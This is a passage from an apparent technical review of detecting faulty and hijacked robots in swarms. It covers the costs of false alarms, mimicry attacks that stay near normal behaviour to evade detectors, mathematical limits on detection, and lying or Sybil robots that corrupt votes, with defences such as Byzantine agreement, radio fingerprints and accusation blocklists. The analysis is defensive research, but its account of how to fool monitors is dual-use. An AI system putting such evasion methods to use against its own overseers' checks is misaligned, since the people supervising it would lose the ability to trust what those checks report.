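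#### Sending a suspect for repair

A mistaken trip to base wastes travelling time, but the swarm keeps the robot. No experiment in *Anticipating Degradation* measured this loss directly, because every robot in its comparison of repair with shutdown was wearing out. The closest evidence comes from varying how early robots returned to base. The swarm usually collected less when robots left at a condition above about 0.8, because they interrupted their work more often. A wheel at a condition of 0.9 still reaches 98% of its maximum speed, so recalling a robot in that state is practically a false alarm.

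Acting too early did more harm when the response was to shut the robot down. Yield was roughly level for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6 but fell at higher thresholds because the extra abandoned robots obstructed the replacements. A detector well tuned for repair trips may therefore be too sensitive for shutdowns.

#### Isolating a suspect

Neighbours can also leave a suspect running but stop letting it influence them. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) tested this in simulated flocks of robots modelled on young locusts, and gives the most direct evidence of the harm false flags do. Each robot sees its neighbours through a camera and tries to keep a set distance from them, so a robot stuck in place holds the others back. A moving camera makes it hard to tell which neighbours are moving, so each robot regularly pauses for a little over half a second to look. It suspects any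 neighbour that stays still the whole time that neighbour is in view during the pause.

Two healthy robots that pause at the same time may suspect each other. In flocks of 40 with no faulty robots, each robot wrongly suspected between one and two neighbours on average, or 10–20% of those it could see. When robots avoided nearby suspects and ignored distant ones, the flock broke into groups heading in different directions.

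Shefi and colleagues tried two gentler responses. Halving the strength of every reaction to a suspect did not work well, but randomly treating each suspect as faulty half the time and as normal otherwise worked much better. With eight of the 40 robots stuck, a flock using the random method was only slightly less well aligned than one with perfect fault detection.

A possible reason, based on the formulas, is that the random rule keeps avoidance at full strength, because a robot moves away from a neighbour that is too close whether it regards that neighbour as faulty or normal. It halves only the attraction to more distant suspects, on average. The rule that halved every reaction also weakened avoidance, so robots probably had more trouble getting around the stuck ones.

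In the same experiments, fewer false flags did not always mean a better flock. With the moving periods unchanged, lengthening the pauses from about 0.65 to 1.45 seconds reduced the average number of wrongly suspected neighbours from 1.70 to 1.30, but the flock's alignment also fell, from 0.85 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pausing also slows the flock even when every robot is healthy.

Isolation can also apply to a robot's data instead of its movements. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), a robot compares data from its usual sources with data it receives through backup paths. If it detects a fault, it uses a backup until the fault clears. A false alarm causes only a temporary change of source, provided the backup is sound.

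#### Checking before acting

A second test can make a harsh response safer if its errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose, using invented rates, that a direct test, such as commanding the suspect to spin its wheels, fails 95% of faulty robots and 5% of healthy ones. When one robot in 20 is faulty, a suspect that fails the test has about a 98% chance of being faulty, up from 70% before the test. When one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance rises from 4% to about 46%.

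The test takes a neighbour away from its work, and at the lower base rate the swarm would test more than 20 healthy robots for each faulty one. Whether this much testing is practical depends on how long each test takes. Slightly more than half of the robots that failed the test would still be healthy. The chance that such a robot is faulty would be above the 11% threshold for shutdown, but the number of false alarms is a good reason to prefer a response that the swarm can reverse.

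## Robots that imitate normal behaviour

An imitation attack, or mimicry, is misbehaviour that an attacker keeps within, or close to, what a detector accepts as normal. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers had extended the immune comparison from files to running programs. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji review this work, in which a detector learns the sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that a program normally makes and flags unusual ones. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion disguised to avoid detection, and showed that one could get past a published detector.

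Pathogens imitate their hosts too. Some streptococci are coated in hyaluronic acid, which human tissue also contains, and the immune system largely ignores this coat. So even a real immune system does not reliably catch an intruder that resembles the body.

### From broken robots to hijacked ones

The argument for using fault detectors against attackers has four premises:

1. A detector that compares robots' behaviour with normal behaviour catches most broken robots.
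2. A hijacked robot that harms the swarm must behave differently from a normal one.
3. The difference appears in the features that the detector measures.
4. The difference is about as large as the one a fault causes.

If all four premises are true, the detector should catch hijacked robots about as often as broken ones. But the main detector studies support only the first premise, because Tarapore and colleagues (2017), Carminati and colleagues (2024) and O'Keeffe (2025) tested robots with faults and wear, but none under hostile control.

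The second premise is mostly true, although a hijacked robot that only eavesdrops can behave normally. The third is weaker because a robot that leads others to the wrong place may move just as a normal robot does, and a detector that measures only movement would then miss it.

The fourth premise fails because a fault does not adapt to the detector. A jammed wheel affects a robot's movement in the same way whatever the neighbours are measuring, whereas an attacker can choose how the robot behaves. A detector's average result over a list of faults is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an attacker, and its worst result is a better guide. In foraging, for example, the 2017 detector did fairly well on average but almost never identified a robot with an offset range-and-bearing sensor. An attacker could deliberately try to go undetected as that robot did.

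A working robot can also easily fake some signs of a fault. In *Fault Detection and Identification by Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Clemente and Feletti study robots that may permanently stop working, and prove that dependable detection is impossible in nine of twelve theoretical models. In the other three, the robots can show one another coloured lights. A crashed robot can no longer change its light, but a hijacked one can.

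A fault detector could still catch an attacker who knows nothing about the detector or makes no effort to hide, because the attack may cause behaviour as conspicuous as a fault.

### A limit on every detector

How well any detector can do depends on how much hostile behaviour differs from normal behaviour. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance. Let P(x) be the probability that a hostile robot produces the observation x, and Q(x) the probability that a normal robot does. The distance is

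D = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

summed over all possible observations. It is 0 if the two kinds of robot behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same observation.

D is also the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of observations. A detector flags some set A of observations, so its true positive rate is P(A) and its false positive rate is Q(A). Therefore

true positive rate − false positive rate = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ D.

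This limit applies to every detector, whether it uses simulated T cells or a neural network. If D is 0.1 and the detector wrongly flags 2% of normal robots, it can catch at most 12% of hostile ones in each observation window. With one hostile robot in a swarm of 20, at most 24% of its flags would be correct.

Watching a robot for longer can make an imitator much easier to detect. If the distance between imitated and normal behaviour is D in one window, it can be as large as 1 − (1 − D)ⁿ over n independent windows. For D = 0.1 and twenty windows, that is about 0.88. With 2% false alarms, the maximum possible detection rate rises from 12% for one window to about 90% for twenty.

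How close a detector can get to that limit depends on the kind of imitation. Suppose that in 10% of windows, one hostile robot does something normal robots never do. Another hostile robot turns in 55% of windows, while normal robots turn in 45%. Both are at a distance of 0.1 from normal behaviour in a single window, but the evidence against them builds up at very different rates.

| Independent windows | Distance if the robot sometimes does something no normal robot does | Distance if the robot only turns slightly more often |
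|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

In the second case, a detector that wrongly flagged about 2% of normal robots after twenty windows would catch only about 13% of hostile ones. The distance would take roughly 240 windows to reach 0.88. At ten seconds per window, that is 40 minutes, and it would take longer in practice because successive windows from the same robot are not independent.

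The distance also depends on what the detector measures. Reducing a robot's behaviour to six yes-or-no features can make hostile and normal behaviour look more alike, but never less alike. If the hostile part of the behaviour affects none of these features, D is 0 and watching the robot for longer does not help to detect it.

### Keeping evidence from one cycle to the next

The 2017 detector clears its list of verdicts every ten seconds, and in the 2024 method the swarm's verdicts in one cycle have no effect on the next. This suits faults that clear up, but against an imitator it throws away much of the benefit of watching for longer. (The 2017 detector does keep some evidence, because it estimates how often a robot turns from all its past observations of that robot.)

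Suppose a detector flags a hostile robot in 12% of cycles and a normal one in 2%. Over ten minutes, or 60 cycles, the hostile robot would average about seven flags and the normal one about one. If the swarm acted only on robots with five or more flags, it would catch about 86% of hostile robots and misidentify 0.7% of normal ones as hostile.

This calculation assumes that each cycle's errors are independent. In practice, false alarms tend to occur in consecutive cycles, as they did for the healthy robots that were slow to find the flock, so a simple count would flag more normal robots than calculated.

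O'Keeffe's antibody population model accumulates evidence over time, so several weak signs can add up to a declared fault. But O'Keeffe designed it for wear, which leaves a similar trace each time. If a hostile robot varied its behaviour, the evidence might not build up in any one record.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the measurements

Control theorists have studied the extreme case, in which the distance is effectively zero. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an attack undetectable if the measurements it produces are ones that the system could also have produced with no attack, from some other starting state. If y is the sequence of measurements, x₁ and x₂ are two starting states and u is the attacker's input, the condition is

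y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

If a misbehaving robot produces measurements that a normal robot could also produce, a monitor that has only those measurements and does not know the starting state cannot tell the two apart, however much computing power it has. For example, if a swarm knows a robot's position only from the robot's own reports, the robot could report a normal journey while making a quite different one.

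The definition applies to exact mathematical models, but real robots have noisy sensors and unpredictable wheels. Noise helps the attacker because a small deviation can pass for an ordinary error. However, an attack that is undetectable with one set of measurements may be exposed by adding a sensor the attacker does not control.

### Malicious robots that pass as members

Sargeant (2019), in *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, simulated attacks on swarms whose robots were too simple for encryption or authentication. Hostile robots could therefore pass as members. Robots accepted any message in the right format with values in the permitted range, so they could not distinguish false directions from true ones.

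In one task, a searching robot had to find a target by following directions that the other robots passed along. Hostile robots gave it false directions. In one of the harder settings, with 90 ordinary robots, the searcher succeeded about 22% of the time with one hostile robot and never with ten.

Sargeant then added a separate group of guard robots. They treated a robot as suspect if it stood still or travelled farther in a straight line than the swarm's program allowed, and they removed suspects from the simulation. With guards, the searcher always succeeded in the setting above, and its success rate was at least 56% in every one of the 3,600 combinations of settings in the open arena.

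These results came with many false alarms. In tests of the rule against standing still, the number of mistaken flags was typically about half the number of innocent robots. In some runs of the combined system that began with few innocent robots, the guards removed every innocent robot. Sargeant was not concerned about the errors because the aim was to prove the concept, and tighter settings could have reduced them. But these trials were judged only by the searcher's success, so losing innocent robots mattered much less than it would in a swarm where every robot does part of the work.

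Sargeant argues that anomaly detection, which learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it, is not viable in swarms because every deployment has different surroundings and starting positions, the robots often move at random, and each one sees only its own neighbourhood. This is a good objection to relying on a single record of normal behaviour, but it is less convincing against detectors that compare robots with their current neighbours, since the crossregulation detector kept false positives to about 1% while healthy swarms changed tasks.

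Sargeant's own rules caught simulated attackers that broke known limits, but those attackers did not change their behaviour once the guards arrived. Sargeant expects such rules to protect a swarm only until an attacker works them out. Someone would then have to recover the robots to update the rules.

### Hostile robots in a surveillance swarm

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) tests imitation more directly. Its method learns only from examples of normal behaviour, as negative selection does, though it is not immune-inspired. The swarm had to spread out and watch over an area. Every three seconds, the robots broadcast their positions. Each then worked out which part of the area was closer to it than to any other robot, and moved towards the middle of that part.

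Because the robots keep out of one another's regions, a hostile robot that settles at a chosen spot drives the others away and can then stop the swarm from noticing what happens there. Wenger and colleagues gave the hostile robot five strategies. In one it did not hide where it was going, and in the other four it disguised its approach to varying degrees, in one case by reporting false positions.

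The detector is a neural network that estimates how likely a movement is for a normal robot in the same situation, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. Taking the situation into account is important because normal robots also move differently when a hostile one pushes them aside. The researchers trained the network on 350 simulated runs with no hostile robots. They compared three ways of turning its estimates into a verdict:

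- flag a robot after a single unlikely movement
- flag it if the number of unlikely movements is too high to be chance
- flag it if the average logarithm of the likelihoods of all its movements is too low

The first rule caught many hostile robots but wrongly flagged too many normal ones, because a robot that makes enough movements will eventually make an odd one. The second rule usually missed the robot that reported false positions, which was detectable only from the single movement when it began to report its true position. The average worked best overall, because either one extremely unlikely movement or many slightly unlikely ones can lower it.

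In 1,000 simulated runs for each strategy, the averaging rule caught at least 80% of hostile robots of every type and wrongly flagged less than 5% of normal ones. It caught fewer of the hostile robots that imitated normal behaviour more closely. Detection was only slightly worse in 206 runs with three to five real robots, although the network was trained entirely in simulation. False position reports were harder to catch in these runs because the area was small, which made the jump to the true position small.

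This is good evidence that a detector can catch hostile robots without having seen any beforehand. A detection rate of at least 80% with less than 5% false alarms is possible only if the total variation distance between hostile and normal robots' reported movements is at least 0.75, so all five kinds of hostile robot moved very differently from normal ones over a whole run, according to those reports. The result may not extend to closer imitations, which could have a much smaller distance. The researchers did not adjust the hostile strategies in response to the detector.

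False alarms would also be a problem in larger swarms. If one robot in a swarm of 20 were hostile, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would mean that slightly more than half of the flagged robots were not hostile. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% lowered the detection rate, especially on the real robots.

Keeping evidence from earlier in a run did not always help either. Some hostile robots were flagged early but later passed as normal because a series of ordinary movements had raised their average. A system that also recorded each robot's worst period would avoid this, but a bad start would count against a healthy robot for longer.

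### Imitators and classifiers that learn together

The researchers in Wenger's study designed the disguises by hand. In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) used a computer to develop imitators and detectors in competition with each other. They wanted to watch animals or robots move and discover the rules they follow, not to improve security.

The method has two populations of programs. Each model controls a robot and tries to pass as a genuine member of the swarm. Each classifier watches a recording of movement and decides whether it came from a genuine robot or an imitator. A model's reward is the share of classifiers it fools. A classifier's reward is

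½ · (share of genuine recordings it accepts + share of imitations it rejects).

The most successful programs in each population are used to produce the next generation, so imitators and classifiers improve in response to each other. Li and colleagues point out that generative adversarial networks, which others developed independently to produce realistic images, use essentially the same idea.

If rejecting an imitation counts as a true positive and rejecting a genuine recording as a false positive, the reward equals ½ · (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate). The total variation limit therefore caps the reward at ½ · (1 + D). Against a perfect imitator, the reward is ½, the same as for guessing.

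Li and colleagues placed an imitating robot among genuine ones and recorded all their paths. Their method accurately inferred the rules that simulated robots used to gather or to push objects into clusters, and it also worked with physical robots. The robots were identical and followed simple rules that linked what they sensed directly to how they moved. Keeping the control program secret may give little protection to swarms like these, because an observer can infer how it works from the robots' movements.

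Li and colleagues suggest using the classifiers to detect abnormal behaviour. A classifier trained against a long series of improving imitators should be harder to fool than one trained on a fixed list of faults. But these imitators only had to pass as genuine. A hostile robot must also do some harm, which should make a good disguise harder to keep up. To train a detector for swarm security, researchers would probably need to reward the imitators for causing harm as well as for escaping notice.

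Li and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which people watched real and simulated shoals of fish. The simulation matched the real shoals on the measures its designers had chosen, but people could still tell the two apart. An imitation that matches real behaviour on one set of measures may therefore still be detected by an observer who uses others.

### What a robot reports about itself

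A robot can imitate normal behaviour much more easily when the detector relies on data the robot itself reports. In the 2017 detector, the three turning features depend on a value that the observed robot transmits. The observer's only check on this value is the distance it has seen the robot travel. That check was meant to catch unintentional errors, and it confirms only that the robot has moved.

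The observer could estimate the turning without the report. It already tracks each neighbour's position, so it could compare the neighbour's direction of travel in one five-second period with that in the next. A robot at top speed covers 25 cm in that time, so with position errors of about a centimetre, each direction would be accurate to within a few degrees. The estimate would be worse for slow robots and would miss quick turns in opposite directions. Designers would have to decide whether avoiding reliance on the report is worth the loss of accuracy.

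The 2024 classifiers with numerical features similarly rely on self-reported wheel speeds. They were trained on data from robots that sent their actual readings, even when other parts had failed, so the training did not teach them that a report might be false. Adding examples in which the reported speeds disagree with the distance travelled could teach them to treat such a mismatch as suspicious.

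O'Keeffe's model depends on self-reports most of all, because each robot judges itself. For the model to work against hijacked robots, neighbours would have to run the calculation on data they had collected themselves. They could measure a robot's speed and turning from outside, but probably not its power use, which is the earliest sign of motor wear.

Even Wenger's detector uses only the positions that robots report. In the laboratory, a camera system independently recorded the real robots' positions. A swarm working elsewhere could compare reported positions with what nearby robots sense, at least over short distances.

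### When the standard of normal drifts

A detector that keeps learning can come to accept almost any change in behaviour if it is slow enough. Suppose a robot compares its speed in each time window with its average over the previous ten windows, and raises an alarm if it has dropped by more than 1 cm a second. If a wearing motor loses 0.1 cm a second in every window, the current speed is at most 0.55 cm a second below the recent average. A robot that started at 5 cm a second would stop after 50 windows without raising an alarm.

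A fixed minimum of 3 cm a second would catch the same robot after about 20 windows. But it would also flag a healthy robot whose new task required slow movement, which is the problem that continuous learning was supposed to solve. A compromise would be to let the standard of normal adapt only within limits that engineers set in advance.

The crossregulation model is less exposed to this kind of drift because it compares a robot with its neighbours' current behaviour and keeps no long-term average. A single robot that changes slowly will stand out once it differs enough from the rest. The risk comes from several robots changing together, because they can make each other look normal. Two broken robots can already do this by chance, and an attacker who controlled several robots could do it deliberately.

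The standard for normal behaviour can also be wrong, as it was in O'Keeffe's tests once most of the swarm was wearing out. O'Keeffe suggests that a well-calibrated memory of known faults could correct for this, but that would help only against attacks the swarm had met before.

### Making imitation harder

One response to imitation is to look for harm instead, as danger theory proposes, because a hostile robot must eventually do some. The total variation distance D between the robot's measured behaviour and normal behaviour gives this approach some mathematical support. If the harm a robot does in each window depends only on the behaviour the detector measures, and can be no greater than H, then a hostile robot does at most D · H more harm on average than a normal one. An imitator with a distance of 0.1 could therefore do at most 0.1H of extra harm per window on average. A detector that rarely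 catches attackers can still limit the damage if it forces them to stay close to normal behaviour.

Wenger and colleagues found some evidence that hostile robots are easier to detect when they do harm. For one of the more aggressive strategies, the detection rate rose from 88% to 96% when they left out hostile robots that had failed to reach their goal. But they also describe a hostile robot that kept control of its target while moving almost normally, because it happened to start in a good position.

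Harm can also show up as a missing result. In Sargeant's second task, robots had to find simulated landmines and gather in groups of four to disarm them. Decoy mines trapped robots by keeping them waiting for a disarming that would never happen. Every robot was following its program correctly, so searching for abnormal robots would not have helped. Sargeant instead had the robots leave if enough of them had gathered and the mine was still there. With this rule, the swarm cleared all the real mines. It took about as long as usual with four decoys and tended to take longer with nine.

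Checking results works when robots know what result to expect and when. It is harder in a surveillance swarm, because an area where nothing is happening looks the same as one where a hostile robot is hiding activity.

Another defence is to test suspects under conditions they cannot predict. Li and colleagues note that a classifier that chooses the conditions may uncover information that watching alone does not reveal. In an earlier study, they let classifiers control the stimulus that a single simulated agent responded to. They did not design that experiment to catch hostile robots, but the same principle applies, because two kinds of robot that behave alike in ordinary conditions may behave very differently in unusual ones and so be easier to tell apart.

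The test would have to show what a robot is trying to do, as well as what it can do. Commands to stop or spin the wheels, which O'Keeffe and colleagues used to diagnose faults, would not expose a hijacked robot in good working order. In the surveillance task, a neighbour could instead move to a randomly chosen place. A normal robot would then shift to the new middle of its region, which the others could calculate. A hostile robot would have to either follow the same rule, perhaps giving up its chosen spot, or stay and reveal itself.

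Such tests would take robots away from their work, and a hostile robot might cooperate until the test was over. Repeating the tests at random times would make this harder to sustain, since the robot would have to abandon its goal each time. The neighbours would also need to observe its response directly and report it honestly.

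## Robots that lie about other robots

Immune-inspired detectors often pool the observations of several robots, so that if one robot misjudges a neighbour, the others outvote it. Pooling corrects honest errors because they tend to differ from robot to robot, but it may fail when several hijacked robots give the same false report.

### How few lies it takes

The 2017 crossregulation detector needs at least six votes to settle a case by majority. If exactly six arrive and the honest voters are right, two false votes don't change the verdict, but four reverse it. Three cause a tie, and the published algorithm does not specify how to break it.

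Four liars in a swarm of 20 can improve their chances of all being among the six voters on a healthy robot by gathering around it, because the voters are robots in its neighbourhood. They can also vote early, which helps because voting can end as soon as the sixth vote arrives. If the six voters were drawn at random from the healthy robot's 19 companions, all four liars would be among them about 0.4% of the time.

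Even fewer lies can corrupt two other stages. One is the majority vote on each feature of a neighbour's signature, which has no minimum number of reporters. If three robots report on a neighbour, two liars among them can change its signature, even in the records of an honest robot that sees it clearly.

The last stage, in which verdicts spread through the swarm, is the weakest. In the algorithm that Tarapore and colleagues published, a robot adds any verdict it receives to its own list, stops voting on the robot concerned and passes the verdict on. A single lying robot could therefore spread a verdict on which no robot had voted. The robots clear their lists every ten seconds, so the liar would have to keep repeating the message, but the message is only four bytes long. The rules were meant for faulty robots rather than lying ones, and they are reasonable for that purpose because a robot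 with a jammed wheel can still count votes.

### Shielding, framing and fake identities

Lying robots can protect a misbehaving robot by voting that its behaviour is normal. Robots vote on a behaviour signature rather than on an individual robot, so the misbehaving robot can cast one of the four votes itself. If they succeed, the swarm is about as badly off as it would be without a detector.

Framing an innocent robot is worse, because the attacker induces an autoimmune reaction in which the swarm shuts down or isolates a healthy member. Voting on signatures increases the harm, since false votes against a common signature could mark every healthy robot that shows it as abnormal. Each healthy robot removed also raises the liars' share of the remaining votes.

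The third harm comes from Sybil attacks, in which one robot pretends to be several and so gets several votes under a rule of one vote per voter. The 2017 robots identify themselves only by number, so a robot that used four numbers could decide a case alone.

These robots send their votes through the range-and-bearing device, which also gives the receiver the sender's position, but they don't use that position to check the votes. An e-puck is 7.5 cm across and the simulated position error is typically about a centimetre, so a receiver could reject several "voters" that seem to be in the same place. This would not help with verdicts that other robots relayed.

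### Limits on agreement among liars

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals of the Byzantine army who must agree on a plan although some are traitors, the source of the term "Byzantine robot". Their classical result is that if messages are unsigned, agreement is possible only when there are more than three times as many participants as liars.

Robot A has observed a suspect robot and reports to robots B and C. A tells B that the suspect is faulty, but C tells B that A called it healthy. B cannot tell whether A gave them different reports or C is misquoting A. If B and C always believe what A tells them directly, a lying A can make them disagree. If they sometimes doubt A, a lying C can make B reject an honest report from A.

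A fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B now takes the majority of three reports: what A told it, what C says A said, and what D says A said. If A is honest, at most one of the three is false. If A is the liar, then B, C and D are all honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

Fagiolini and Bicchi's *On the Robust Synthesis of Logical Consensus Algorithms for Distributed Intrusion Detection* gives a second classical condition, on the network. With L liars, any two robots need at least 2L + 1 separate routes between them. The first condition allows six liars in a swarm of 20, but the second then requires every robot to have at least 13 neighbours.

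When a robot broadcasts by radio, all its neighbours hear the same message, so it cannot send them conflicting reports. Fagiolini and Bicchi explain that this relaxes the first condition, leaving only the condition on routes. Digital signatures also help, because C can no longer misquote A. But a hijacked robot can still sign a false message, and common signatures take up about 64 bytes, sixteen times the length of a whole message in the 2017 detector.

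Agreement is also not enough, because the honest robots could all agree on a false verdict if most of the witnesses lied. A case needs at least 2L + 1 votes for the honest witnesses to outvote L liars, so six votes are enough against two liars and seven against three.

This has to hold in every neighbourhood, which is much harder to achieve than an honest majority across the swarm. A robot at the edge of a flock may have only three others in range, enough to withstand one liar. Neighbours also change as the robots move, so a robot cannot know how many of the next six voters will be liars, and the route that carried one report may be gone before the next one is sent.

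### Checking neighbours against known rules

Basing a vote on rules that every robot knows can make it more trustworthy. In *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2011), each robot monitors whether its neighbours obey the traffic rules of a shared space. But a monitor sees only part of a neighbour's surroundings, so the neighbour may be braking for something the monitor cannot see.

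The monitor therefore checks whether any arrangement of unseen robots would justify what the neighbour is doing. In their highway example, a car must return to the right-hand lane when that lane is free, so a car that stays in the second lane should have another car to its right. If the monitor can see that no car is there, the car in the second lane is breaking the rules. If the monitor cannot see the whole area, it classes that car as uncertain and records where the hidden car would have to be.

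The monitors then combine their records and keep only the explanations that fit every record. In one simulation, four cars watched a fifth that stayed in the second lane for no reason. None of the four could tell from its own observations that the fifth was misbehaving. After two rounds of messages, two of them could, and after three rounds all four agreed that it was.

Checking a robot's actions against rules suits a lone scout much better than comparing it with the majority, because a rare action is acceptable whenever the rules allow it. But Fagiolini and colleagues explicitly assume that monitors report honestly and do not collude with the car they are watching. When the monitors' records are combined, one false report that the hidden area was empty could rule out the only explanation for an innocent car's behaviour.

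Fagiolini and Bicchi deal with false monitors in their work on consensus. A robot that can observe an event itself relies on its own sensors, while any other robot waits for reports from 2L + 1 neighbours and adopts the majority report. In their five-robot example, one faulty robot misled two others when each robot copied a neighbour, but misled none under the majority rule.

In a larger simulation, they designed a network of 50 computers to withstand two liars. One always reported the opposite of what it detected, and the other always reported that nothing had happened. All the other computers recognised a simulated intrusion after 17 rounds.

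The majority rule would fix the weakest stage of the crossregulation detector. A robot would accept a relayed verdict only if at least L + 1 neighbours reported it, since with at most L liars, at least one of those neighbours must be honest. However, Fagiolini and Bicchi's method requires a limit on the number of liars and a complete map of a network that never changes. Martini, Di Baccio and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Network Agreement on Logical Information*, removed the need to know each robot's neighbours in advance and ran their version on low-cost hardware. A robot still needs at least 2L + 1 neighbours to be sure of outvoting L liars.

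### Radio fingerprints against fake identities

Robots can't rely on a vote if one robot can cast several votes. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) identifies senders by the physical properties of their radio signals. A signal reaches the receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls and objects, so its strength varies with direction in a pattern that depends on the sender's position. Identities that transmit from the same robot have nearly the same pattern, whatever names and positions they report.

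Measuring the pattern normally takes a large array of antennas. Gil and colleagues had a small quadrotor spin in place and combined the readings it took as it turned. The quadrotor used these readings to give each sender a confidence score between 0 and 1, and treated senders that scored below 0.5 as fake.

They tested this indoors with up to ten ground robots, one of which could invent two to nine extra identities, and compared it with a simpler method that uses only overall signal strength.

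| Attacker | Fingerprint: fakes caught | Fingerprint: genuine robots flagged | Signal strength: fakes caught | Signal strength: genuine robots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing its transmission power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In another experiment, two quadrotors had to position themselves close to the robots they served. Fake robots drew them an average of 3.77 metres away from the best positions. Using the confidence scores from the fingerprints as weights reduced the error to 2 centimetres.

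A crossregulation detector could weight votes in the same way, but its false alarms would remove some honest votes. If exactly six honest neighbours could vote, and each had a 3% to 6% chance of being mistaken for a fake, at least one would lose its vote in roughly 17% to 31% of cycles, and the swarm would reach no verdict in those cycles.

The method assumes that attackers have a single antenna and that the robots taking the measurements are honest. Open ground is harder for it than a room because there are fewer reflections. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, a genuine robot directly in line with an attacker looked like a fake, but three degrees of separation were enough to tell them apart. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (2020) points out that noisy signals can give only probabilistic guarantees.

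Very small robots may not be able to carry the equipment either. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) proposes a single-antenna version that uses small tags to reflect the signals. Whatever the hardware, a fingerprint shows only that a vote comes from a separate robot, so four real hijacked robots would pass the test and could still decide a case.

### Blocklists built from accusations

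In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues assume that an honest robot never accuses another honest robot. Any accusation then proves that at least one of the two robots is Byzantine, because either the accused is guilty or the accuser is lying.

Every robot signs its accusations, and the others pass them on until the whole swarm has them. Each robot then looks for the largest set of accuser–accused pairs in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both members of each pair. A blocked robot can keep working and forwarding messages, but the others ignore its observations.

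In their example, a swarm of seven robots tracks a moving target, and robots 1 and 6 report false sightings. Robot 0 drives to the place that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses it. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6, while robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both liars. The swarm pairs accusers with the robots they accused, 0 with 1 and 3 with 6, and blocks all four. It loses two honest observers, robots 0 and 3, but still trusts robots 2, 4 and 5.

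This sacrifice limits the harm liars can do. Each blocked pair contains at least one liar, so L liars can never get more than L honest robots blocked. Four liars in a swarm of 20 could get at most four honest robots blocked, whereas under the 2017 voting rule they could frame one robot after another. The swarm can block every liar only if, for any group of k liars, at least k different honest robots have exchanged accusations with them.

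Wardega and colleagues simulated much larger attacks than most swarm studies do.

| Task | Honest robots | Byzantine robots | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a target | 200 | 100 | Sightings of the target |
| Synchronising clocks | 100 | 45 | The time |
| Working out positions | 120 | 50 | The sender's own position |

In all three tasks, the honest robots eventually blocked every Byzantine one and performed normally from then on. An older method used for comparison, which discards the most extreme values a robot receives, failed in both tasks where it could be applied. When set to withstand all 100 false trackers, it discarded so much that news of the real target could not spread. When set to withstand 15, it allowed some robots to follow the target, but the false reports never lost their influence.

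In the clock task, only 50 robots could read the reference clock, and only they could make accusations. Blocking 45 liars must therefore also have blocked 45 of those 50. The remaining five were enough to keep the clocks right, but a slightly larger attack would have left no trusted clock.

The attackers in these tests sent false observations, not false accusations, so only the proof supports the claim that the system protects against framing. The proof assumes that honest robots are never wrong, but the crossregulation detector raises false alarms. If one honest robot wrongly accused another, both would be blocked. Ten such mistakes would block a whole swarm of 20 if no robot were involved in more than one. At the error rates calculated earlier, a swarm of that size could raise more than ten false alarms within an hour.

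Wardega and colleagues leave the problem of mistaken accusations to future work. Until someone solves it, a swarm could accuse a robot only when its vote is almost certainly a lie, such as a vote on a robot too far away for the voter to have seen. The detector's own verdicts should not count as accusations.

The scheme also assumes that membership is fixed and that a trusted authority issues every identity before the swarm sets out. This rules out invented identities but does not suit swarms that robots can join during operation.

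### Tokens that make false reports costly

Strobel and colleagues use a blockchain, a shared record that is copied across the robots and is very hard to alter. A program on the blockchain manages digital tokens. Robots earn tokens for useful information and lose them for harmful information, and a robot without tokens can no longer influence the swarm.

They tested the system with real and simulated robots that had to estimate what fraction of a floor's tiles were white. It neutralised harmful robots without human help. The robotics news site Rocking Robots reported that the extra demand on processors, memory and disk space was manageable. The robots still needed far more of all three than they would for six-bit signatures and four-byte messages.

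Tokens could also discourage fake identities. If only genuine members receive tokens at the start, a robot gains nothing by splitting its share among several identities. Unlike the 2017 detector, tokens also give the swarm a record of which robots have been unreliable.

Votes about robots are harder to check than estimates of a floor. The program has no direct measurement of the floor, so it compares each report with the others. This is fair when every robot can sample the same floor, because the honest majority of the whole swarm sets the standard. But only the few robots near a suspect can observe it. If four of six witnesses lie, the two honest ones will look wrong and lose their tokens, while the liars gain more.

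A swarm could reduce this risk by delaying payment until robots from elsewhere have examined the suspect. The delay would matter little if the suspect were slowly wearing out, but a great deal if it were blocking a corridor.

### Supplying trusted votes to an immune-inspired detector

None of these studies connects its defence to an immune-inspired detector. In 2025, Wenger and colleagues described work on detecting hostile robots of any kind as still limited. None of the attackers they simulated lies about other robots.

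Their detector suggests a simpler approach, which is to avoid voting. A robot can judge another on its own, using the positions the other robot broadcasts, so false witnesses have no vote to corrupt. A crossregulation detector could likewise let each robot act only on what it had seen itself, at least for mild responses such as ignoring a suspect's messages. But it would lose the protection against noise that pooling provides, and different robots would reach different verdicts.

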